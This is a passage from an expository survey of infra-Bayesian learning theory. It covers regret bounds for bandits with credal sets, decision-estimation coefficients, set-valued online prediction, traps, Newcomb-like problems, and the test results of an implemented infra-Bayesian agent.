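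An agent with this guarantee may still do worse than is possible in its actual environment. If the lift never stalls, but no law in the class rules out stalling, the agent may keep taking the ramp forever. The agent also may not discover which law is true. If the stall rate stays at 0.1, the agent can't tell from its observations whether rates up to 0.5 were permitted all along. The theorem doesn't apply if the environment violates every law in the class. Adding the law "anything may happen" doesn't help, since the guarantee for that law is only the lowest possible reward. And because the guarantee concerns an expected long-run total, the agent may do badly while it learns.

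### Slot machines with credal sets

The regret bounds below show how fast an agent can learn. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Classical theory assumes that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead gives each arm a fixed credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows the possible assignments of credal sets to arms but not the true one.

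One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema, along two roads that each cross a third road. The expected number of their trips is an unknown constant $\theta_A$, and the expected traffic on the third road is another unknown constant $\theta_D$. How the residents divide between beach and cinema can change from day to day for any reason, including the lights themselves. If both crossings show them red for a time $r$ and green for a time $g$, the expected total waiting time is

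$$\frac12\cdot\frac{r^2\,\theta_A+2g^2\,\theta_D}{g+r}$$

however they divide. Treating the crossings alike hedges against the unknown split, as the coin toss did in Ellsberg's urn. The city still needs to learn $\theta_A$ and $\theta_D$ in order to choose $r$ and $g$.

Her theorem needs several assumptions. Each credal set must restrict only the average outcome, and must do so through linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply. Finally, a list of $D_Z$ numbers must describe each hypothesis, in such a way that the equations depend linearly on those numbers. Regret is measured against the arm with the highest lower expectation under the true hypothesis, and after $N$ rounds it is at most of the order of

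$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $N$. Here $D_W$ is the number of independent equations and $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses. Average regret per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The number of arms doesn't appear and may be infinite.

The quantity $S$ is the sine of an angle between the equations and the edge of the set of outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equations confine the average outcome to a line. If the line passes 0.995 from the centre, the part inside the disc extends about 0.1 to either side of its midpoint. If the line passes 1 from the centre, it touches the disc at only one point. An error of 0.005 in the line's position can therefore move the worst permitted outcome by about 0.1. This makes nearly tangent lines, for which $S$ is small, hard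 to learn from, and the bound grows as $S$ shrinks.

The proof relies on optimism. The agent keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeatedly plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the agent earns at least that reward, which is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees, so there is no regret. Otherwise, the agent removes a substantial part of the set. The dimension $D_Z$ limits how many times this can happen before the set becomes thin in every relevant direction.

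Requiring equations is a serious restriction. An interval such as "a fault has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5" is a pair of inequalities, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the kind of range that an inspection record supplies. Kosoy reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. She also needs the agent to observe more than its reward, because when the outcome is a single number, a linear equation either fixes that number's average or doesn't constrain it.

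### How hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy drop most of these assumptions. In their framework, a model $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action $a$, and an action may be a whole policy for an episode of many steps. The lower expectation of the reward for action $a$ is $f^M(a)$. They measure regret over $T$ rounds against $T\max_a f^M(a)$, the total expected reward that someone who knew $M$ could guarantee.

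Their main tool is a measure of difficulty called the decision-estimation coefficient. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it for ordinary models in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), as the value of a game between a learner, who picks a distribution over decisions, and an opponent, who picks the problem. A later variant has the form

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\ :\ E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

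Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of models, $\bar M$ is the learner's current estimate, and $p$ is a distribution over actions. The squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_o(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)})^2$, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcome. The condition after the colon keeps only the models that the learner could hardly distinguish from its estimate by acting according to $p$. The coefficient is the largest regret under any of these models. If it is small, the learner can always act so that it either loses little or learns something.

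Suppose the learner thinks each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, but one of them may actually do so with probability $1/2+\Delta$. The squared distance for that arm is about $\Delta^2/2$. If the learner picks each arm half the time, the average squared distance is about $\Delta^2/4$, so the condition allows $\Delta$ up to about $2\varepsilon$. The learner then plays the worse arm half the time and loses $\Delta/2$ on average, which is at most about $\varepsilon$. No other mixture does better, so the coefficient is about $\varepsilon$.

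Credal sets require some changes. If the estimate says that the lift stalls with probability 0.1, and a model permits anything from 0 to 0.2, then the model could have produced exactly what the learner expects. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-way distance, which is zero whenever the first set lies inside the second:

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu).$$

They also replace the reward $f^M(a)$ that the learner would earn in the model's worst case with $f^{\bar M}(a)$, the reward that its estimate predicts. Finally, they soften the cut-off, so that a model somewhat too far from the estimate counts with reduced weight. The result is the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient,

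$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{w}\Big\{E_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[\max_{a'} f^M(a')-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\ :\ E_{M\sim w,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

where $w$ gives the models weights that add up to at most 1. Write $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ for its largest value over all estimates. Their algorithm obtains an estimate in every round and draws its action from the distribution $p$ that attains the minimum among the models still in play. Its regret against the guaranteed value of the true model satisfies

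$$\mathrm{Reg}\ \le\ 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared distance between the estimates and the true model over all rounds is at most $\beta$, and the estimates overstate the reward by at most $\alpha$ in total. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the first term is proportional to $\sqrt{\beta T}$.

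Accurate estimates can't overstate the reward by much for ordinary models, but they can for credal sets. Suppose that under the true model, an arm pays at least 0.7 on average. If the environment always pays 0.8 and the estimate stays at 0.9, the estimate is too high in every round even though it fits the model perfectly.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who makes money if the model is true and the market's forecasts stray from it. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the total wealth stays constant whatever the outcome. A bettor who kept winning would eventually hold more than the total wealth, so the forecasts cannot keep straying from a true model or overstating the reward. For a finite class this gives $\beta=\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. With 1,000 models and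 $\delta=0.01$, the squared distances add up to at most 12.2, however many rounds there are. The overstatement $\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt T$.

They also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its regret below $T^q$ for any $q<1$. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound grows like $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound like $T^{1/2}$.

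For the bandits of 2024, the new method replaces the factor $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and nature picks each transition from a credal set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret over $T$ episodes is of the order of $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, provided the total reward of an episode meets a boundedness condition. An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only after about 40 million episodes, once we adjust for a difference in how the two results scale rewards. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms, which could change it greatly, but it suggests that the gain is mainly theoretical for now.

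### Predicting sets of labels

Some laws are easier to state without probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a car. Physics limits where it can be a moment from now, while the driver decides where within those limits it will go. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each situation $x$ a set of possible labels, and the learner also answers with a set, $A$. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $y$ the label that occurs, the answer is correct when

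$$y\in A\subseteq h^*(x).$$

An answer is overconfident if it leaves out $y$ and underconfident if it includes a label the true hypothesis forbids. The learner never finds out that an answer was underconfident, because a forbidden label never appears.

Hidden mistakes slow learning down. Suppose the label can be 0 or 1 everywhere except at one unknown number $k$, where it is always 1. The learner can answer $\{0,1\}$ the first $m$ times it sees a given number. If it has seen only 1s there, it then switches to $\{1\}$, and it returns to $\{0,1\}$ permanently if a 0 appears. It makes at most $m$ underconfident mistakes, all at $k$. Each overconfident mistake takes at least $m+1$ rounds, so there are at most $N/(m+1)$ of them in $N$ rounds. With 10,000 rounds and $m=100$, the total is at most 199.

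Kosoy proves that, for a finite set of labels, the number of mistakes a hypothesis class allows over $N$ rounds either stays below a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or equals $N$ in the worst case. Classical online learning with single labels has only the two extremes. She computes the constant from a tree of situations and labels in which an adversary can force a mistake at each relevant branch. For the middle case with finitely many hypotheses, her algorithm takes a weighted vote. When $N is large, it includes a label only if hypotheses with nearly all the weight permit it. It then slightly increases the weight of every hypothesis under which its latest answer was too broad. Those hypotheses hold only a small share of the weight, so the total grows slowly. An overconfident mistake, where the algorithm excluded the label that occurred, shrinks the total because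 it eliminates every hypothesis that forbade that label, and these held at least the small share needed to exclude it. An underconfident mistake, where the answer was too broad, raises the weight of the true hypothesis. Since that weight can never exceed the total, the number of mistakes of both kinds is limited.

These results assume that some hypothesis in the class permits every label that occurs. A single exception, such as a sensor that misreads the car's position once, can eliminate the true hypothesis. Kosoy writes that preliminary attempts to remove this assumption suggest that classical methods don't apply.

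### The cost of computing the policy

The regret bounds are stated in rounds of experience and don't cover the computing time between rounds, which can be long for the market of bettors because it needs one bettor for each model. In the newest result, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a learner for linear bandits with credal sets whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Over $T$ rounds, its regret against the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis grows like $\sqrt T$, the slowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

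The learner summarises the average outcomes it has seen with an ellipsoid. In a simpler version, it plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and enlarges the ellipsoid if the block's average falls outside. Only about $\log n$ blocks can lead to an enlargement, and each adds at most about $n$ to the regret. The other blocks add about $\sqrt n$ each, so the total regret over $T$ rounds is roughly $n+T/\sqrt n$. With a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000 and the total regret is about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improved version monitors a bound on its own regret and ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces the total to about 2,000.

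The method works when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the hypotheses are linear equations. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. It becomes hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of distributions over a finite list), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations may depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis in a slightly more complicated way. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

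Hardness results concern the worst case as problems grow, so small problems may still be manageable. But a finite list of outcomes is the most natural way to describe many tasks, and the hardness results apply to that case. The paper dates from October 2026, and its acknowledgements credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with improving the bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$. Language models also drafted the appendix proofs under the authors' direction, so independent checking would be welcome.

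### What adversarial regret bounds already offer

Another branch of learning theory has long studied hostile environments. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and regret is measured against the single arm that would have earned the most in hindsight. With $K$ arms and $N$ rounds, the best algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{KN}$ without assuming that the rewards follow any law.

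Much of the infra-Bayesian machinery is unnecessary when there are only a few arms. Kosoy and Pathak note that bandits with credal sets and finitely many arms reduce to adversarial bandits, so a standard algorithm achieves the same $\sqrt N$ rate. The arm with the best guaranteed value has an expected reward of at least that value in every round, so an agent that does nearly as well as the best arm in hindsight also does at least nearly as well as the guaranteed value.

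The infra-Bayesian bounds cover some problems with infinitely many arms that adversarial theory does not. Adversarial theory requires the reward in each round to depend on the arm in a regular way, for instance linearly. This condition can fail in the traffic example, because drivers may abruptly change their route when a red light lasts longer than some threshold. Kosoy requires only that the set of permitted responses depend on the arm in a regular way, but the agent competes with the best guaranteed reward, which is a weaker benchmark. She also proves that regret grows only logarithmically with $N$ for some classes, including some repeated two-player games, when the hypotheses are separated by a gap.

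Adversarial bounds also do poorly when actions have delayed effects. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Regret against the guaranteed value avoids this exponential growth.

Hindsight can be a misleading benchmark as well. For example, an agent might play a repeated game with a partner who copies the agent's previous move. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. With the partner's actual moves held fixed, defecting would have been better in every round, so an algorithm with low hindsight regret must defect almost always, and it gets about 1 a round. An agent that always cooperates gets 3. A causal law assigns outcomes to whole policies, so the comparison includes the partner's reactions,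 and the benchmark under the law "the partner copies my last move" is 3. A bandit with credal sets would miss this advantage because it evaluates each round separately, whereas these laws cover whole histories.

### Traps

A partner who never forgives a defection is a trap, since defecting once as an experiment ends all later cooperation. Traps can make a class of laws impossible to learn. Suppose a robot finds two unmarked switches and can press only once. One switch makes every later reward 1, and the other makes every later reward 0. Whichever switch the robot presses is the wrong one in one of the two possible environments, and later experience can't help. If the robot picks at random, its regret is 1/2 in both environments, measured against a robot that knew which switch was good.

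Credal sets can add traps that the actual world doesn't contain. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 a step as long as it leaves a single switch alone. Under one law, anything may happen once it presses the switch, including a reward of 0 forever. Under another law, pressing the switch makes every later reward 1. A robot that presses immediately has a regret of 0.5 under the first law, and one that never presses has a regret of 0.5 under the second. Waiting or randomising only moves regret from one law to the other, because the two regrets always add up to 0.5. The class containing these two laws is therefore not learnable, even if the real switch is harmless. An infra-Bayes optimal policy still exists, but if the first law has the larger prior weight, that policy leaves the switch alone and its regret under the second law stays at 0.5.

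The bandit results avoid traps because a bad round leaves the available credal sets unchanged, and the results for robust Markov decision processes avoid them because the environment resets at the start of each episode. Without resets, ordinary Markov decision processes with finitely many states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. The natural counterpart for credal sets is stricter, because the agent must be able to do this whatever transitions nature selects.

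A simulator or a game meets these conditions easily, but a hospital does not. A robot that gives a patient the wrong medicine can't undo the harm and try another policy. A designer can forbid actions that might be irreversible, or require a person to approve them, and let the robot learn freely among the rest. The regret bound then covers only the permitted actions, and it depends on the designer having recognised the traps beforehand.

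## An implemented infra-Bayesian agent and its test results

The regret theorems describe theoretical agents. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, along with four tests on small problems. Three tests use slot machines, one of which contains a trap. The fourth is Newcomb's problem, in which the environment predicts the agent's policy.

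### How the program works

The agent's beliefs are a set of a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets that kept the agent consistent in Ellsberg's urn. To build the set, a designer takes a weighted average of hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, when there are grounds for assigning weights, and a union when there are not. The worst hypothesis in a union determines its value. The designer can also nest these operations, for example by leaving open whether a machine is safe or risky and, within each case, giving even odds on which arm pays more.

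The set usually has infinitely many members, but the program stores only the corners where a policy's value can be lowest. These corners are enough to find the exact minimum, because the value is linear in the a-measure and so is lowest at a corner.

At each step, the program scores every policy in a finite list by its lowest value under the stored a-measures. The policies may be random, such as "pull the left arm with probability 0.3". The program picks the policy with the highest score, draws an action from it, and observes the result. It then applies the infra-Bayesian update to each stored a-measure and rescales the set. The update is linear and creates no new corners, so the program never has to search for them.

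On a slot machine, the record of an arm is the number of pulls $N$ and the number of rewards $R$, since the order doesn't matter. An arm with reward probability $p$ produces any particular sequence with those counts with probability $p^R(1-p)^{N-R}$. Suppose an a-measure gives equal weight to $p=0.3$ and $p=0.7$, and three pulls give two rewards. The observed sequence has probability 0.063 if $p=0.3$ and 0.147 if $p=0.7$, so the weight on 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a reward on the next pull is 0.58.

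All four problems are stateless, so an action never changes what the agent can do next. Without this restriction, there would quickly be too many policies to score. With ten successive choices between two actions, and one of two observations after each, a deterministic policy specifies an action at 1,023 decision points, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems, continuous states and large classes of hypotheses to future work.

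### Two tests on ordinary slot machines

The first test checked the code by comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent had a single a-measure, containing the same hypotheses with the same weights as the Bayesian agent. With only one a-measure there is no worst case to consider, so the two agents should behave identically. They behaved identically on four two-armed machines when run with the same random seeds.

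In the second test, the reward probabilities change every round, and the agent's only information about them is that arm 1 stays between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower expectations are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2. Its expected reward in a round is at most 0.3 below that of the better arm, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall 0.5 below, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

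That comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent only because of the priors given to the Bayesian agents. Aryal and colleagues gave each one a prior that put all its weight on one corner of the permitted range, and some of those priors lead the agent to choose arm 1. They point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2. The test still illustrates that a maximin agent's choice depends only on the ranges, whereas a Bayesian also needs a prior.

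The agent also keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 pays better for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behaviour, because whatever controls the rewards might be luring the agent to arm 1. I think this is too generous for a long game. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent using a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits would earn only about 0.014 less per round than the best single arm in hindsight, ignoring constants. It would still earn about 0.386 per round in the worst case, provided nobody can foresee its random draws, and about 0.686 if arm 1 always paid 0.7.

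### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if Omega has predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Depending on the prediction, one-boxing pays $10 or $0, and two-boxing pays $11 or $1.

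Omega examines the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability $p$. If Omega's accuracy is $\alpha$, it predicts one-boxing with probability

$$q=p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

A perfect predictor ($\alpha=1$) therefore predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes, and a useless one ($\alpha=0.5$) guesses at random. The opaque box adds $10q$ to the expected reward, since two-boxers take that box too, and the transparent box adds 1 whenever the agent two-boxes. The total is

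$$10q+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+p\,(20\alpha-11).$$

This rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above $11/20=0.55$, so the best policy is then to always one-box. It falls with $p$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.55, so the best policy is then to always two-box. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. The program chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

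Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends two-boxing even against a perfect predictor, because the choice can't alter what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because that choice is evidence that the opaque box is full.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent had nothing to learn: Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and Omega's accuracy. Each policy also leads to a single known distribution over rewards, so considering the worst case doesn't change the agent's choice. A Bayesian who scored whole policies with the same formula would one-box too. The test confirms that the program scores policies, whereas many ordinary learners make the mistake of scoring individual actions.

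### Learners that score actions

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers can't tell which. The data might favour careful driving. But if such cars then always drive carefully, people learn this and start cutting in front of them, so careful driving works less well than it did in the experiment.

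Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. After each action, the learner moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it received. Suppose such a learner plays against Omega, a perfect predictor, and currently one-boxes 95% of the time. Omega fills the opaque box 95% of the time, whichever action the learner then draws, so one-boxing yields 9.5 on average and two-boxing yields 10.5. As the learner shifts towards two-boxing, Omega fills the box less often, but two-boxing still yields 1 more under any policy. If the learner's policy settles, it ends up getting 1 a round, when it could have had 10 by always one-boxing.

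Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimated reward, any policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem the only such policy is to two-box, so the learner can't converge to the best policy, which is to one-box.

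A learner may not converge at all. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be, and the agent survives if it is in the other one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional random experiments, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge. Learners that adjust their action probabilities more smoothly, and only slowly come to favour the action they estimate to be best, did converge in experiments on a version with unequal payoffs. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which even these learners move away from the only ratifiable policy.

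The theorem has exceptions that matter for judging the infra-Bayesian result. If Omega forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, instead of reading the probabilities in the policy, the problem becomes an ordinary one and a value-based learner can learn to one-box. A learner that stops experimenting might also happen to stay with one-boxing. Other researchers have shown that learners which assign values to whole policies converge to the best policy they consider, so scoring policies is enough to solve Newcomb's problem, even without credal sets.

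### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

Sets have a different use here, representing Omega. Infra-Bayesian learning theory builds its hypotheses from environments that respond to actions, but Omega responds to a policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) shows how to represent Omega with a set of environments that each respond only to actions.

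Each environment in the set contains a fixed prediction, and the agent has no probabilities for which prediction is true. Maximin alone would make the agent two-box, which is the wrong answer, because if Omega may have predicted anything, the worst case is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The construction therefore has to exclude cases where the agent's action differs from what a perfect predictor predicted. When an action contradicts the prediction, the environment assigns no probability to anything that follows. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

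This leaves distributions $\theta$ whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of a policy becomes

$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_\omega \theta(\omega)\,r(\omega)+\Big(1-\sum_\omega\theta(\omega)\Big)\Big],$$

where the minimum is over the distributions that the policy can produce. The last term counts the missing probability as if it had earned the highest possible reward, so a contradiction can never be the worst case. In the language of a-measures, each $\theta$ has a scale $\lambda$ equal to its total probability and an offset of $1-\lambda$.

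| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | contradiction | 10 |
| Two-box | contradiction | 1 | 1 |

The agent now one-boxes. If this hypothesis is in its class, it must also converge to one-boxing in repeated play to have low regret against the best policy for the hypothesis.

In other problems the agent contradicts the prediction only some of the time. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, including the termite damage. An owner who would refuse loses $10,000 on average.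 Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.

In Gelb's model, suppose the owner would pay but the environment contains the prediction that she would refuse. She gets no letter and loses nothing 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, she gets the letter and pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that probability disappears and counts as a loss of 0. This environment is better for her than the one with the correct prediction, so the lowest value of paying is still −$10,990. The lowest value of refusing is −$10,000, so the agent refuses.

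The model also gives the best answer in counterfactual mugging, where both causal and evidential decision theory fail. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average and refusing earns nothing, although an agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying.

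An earlier version of the theory assigned contradictions an infinite reward. One critic objected that this rules out the impossible cases by hand, so the mathematics only returns the answer the modeller put in. The objection seems right to me for a single round against a known predictor. Kosoy replied that the problems matter because of learning. An agent with such a hypothesis in its class provably approaches the best reward in a wide range of repeated games, including some where ordinary reinforcement learners fail.

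### Where the construction fails

The construction fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The first box always holds $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box when it sees the box is full. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is full, which earns $1 million.

Suppose the agent has this policy but the environment contains the prediction that it would take both boxes, so the second box is empty. Since the agent never sees a full box, it never contradicts the prediction, and all the probability remains. The best it can guarantee is the $1,000 in the first box, and a policy of taking both boxes when the second is full guarantees just as much. Under this model, the agent therefore has no reason to follow the best policy, and it learns to expect an empty box.

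A condition called pseudocausality rules out such cases. Let $C_{\pi^*}$ be the set of histories in which every action agrees with the policy $\pi^*$. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy $\pi^*$ such that any other policy whose possible histories all lie in $C_{\pi^*}$ is also a best policy. This means that a worse policy must differ from $\pi^*$ in some situation that can arise under the worse policy. The case here fails the condition because the worse policy differs only in what it does with a full box, which an agent following it never sees.

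Gelb proves that in pseudocausal problems, the best value in the model approaches the best value in the real problem as the agent gives more weight to the future. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the real problem. In the proof, the agent follows $\pi^*$ in every episode. Any prediction that would lower its reward also contradicts the agent's behavior with at least some fixed probability. Each use of such a prediction removes at least that fraction of the remaining probability, so only a limited number of episodes can go badly before almost no probability is left.

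Noise can fix the transparent-box problem. Suppose Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, with probability $\varepsilon$, when it has predicted that the agent would take both. The agent then occasionally sees a full box, takes only that one, and contradicts the prediction. After $n$ episodes only $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the probability remains. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 37% after 100 episodes and 0.7% after 500, so the model favours the best policy in a long enough series, though still not in a single episode. If Omega errs only once in a million times, the fix takes millions of episodes.

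Kosoy is inclined to accept the failure in the noiseless case. To succeed, an agent would have to keep following a plan for an observation that its hypothesis rules out, but a learner that makes such an observation should discard the hypothesis. Her critic expected more of a learning agent. Functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses what its decision procedure should output wherever anyone runs or predicts it, recommends the best policy in all these problems. Gelb regards the infra-Bayesian version as an approximation to that theory, with the advantage that a program can run it. I find Kosoy's position reasonable because perfect predictors are unlikely to exist, but an agent that meets very accurate predictors only a few times could still have trouble with them.

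### A slot machine with a trap

The last test measures the benefits and drawbacks of caution. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also occasionally loses 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 pulls. That arm's expected payoff is then $0.7-10=-9.3$ a pull.

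The infra-Bayesian agent gives even odds on which arm pays more but, unlike the two Bayesian agents, does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The greedy Bayesian takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other Bayesian uses Thompson sampling: it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the best action under that hypothesis. The table gives each agent's regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

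| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
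| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret in the mostly risky setting implies that it typically pulled that arm once. It learns from the rewards which arm gives higher rewards and then avoids that arm. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times. It could hardly learn that the world was risky, because a risky world looks like a safe one until the first catastrophe, and 100 pulls have a 63% chance of producing one.

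The greedy Bayesian did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when given the correct prior, and a much less accurate prior would also have been enough. If the probability of a risky world is $r$, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of $0.7-10r$ per pull, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 whenever $r$ is above 0.04. A Bayesian who began at even odds would therefore have avoided the trap too. The wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 1%, which is below this threshold, when the true figure was 99%. The result shows how badly a confident mistake can turn out, but a designer who suspected a catastrophe could have protected a Bayesian by giving the risky world more weight.

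When only 1% of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6, about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's 0.4. It pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.4 each time. The medians exaggerate the difference because they leave out the rare worlds where the Bayesian falls into the trap. Including those worlds would raise the Bayesian's average regret by about 6, to roughly 7. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is still more than five times as high. Its caution would be justified if a catastrophe were much worse than the 1,000 points assigned to it, or if nobody could survive one to benefit from the Bayesian's lower average regret.

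The agent allows any probability of a risky world from 0 to 1, so a narrower set would reduce this loss, as it did with the faulty machine. If inspection records showed that at most 3% of worlds were risky, the lower expectation of the better-paying arm would be 0.4, and the agent would pull it. No test varied the width of the set in this way. The tests also didn't include a maximin agent that conditions each distribution separately, so the results don't show whether the a-measures improved any decision.

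Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret is also linear in safe worlds, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of pulls. Over 1,000 pulls, the agent would earn about 400 less than one that knew the world was safe. This is consistent with the regret theorems, which measure regret against the best guaranteed reward. Here that is about 0.3 a pull, which the agent earns. To do better, it would have to find out whether the world is safe, which it can only do by repeatedly pulling the arm that may be trapped.

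## Planning and verification when transition probabilities are intervals

The infra-Bayesian program handles only stateless problems, but most tasks have states. For example, a drone that drifts off course on one move begins the next from a worse position. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process. Versions of it with sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces them to 1973. These versions require designers to list every state in advance, but a computer can then find a policy and its guarantee in models with millions of transitions.

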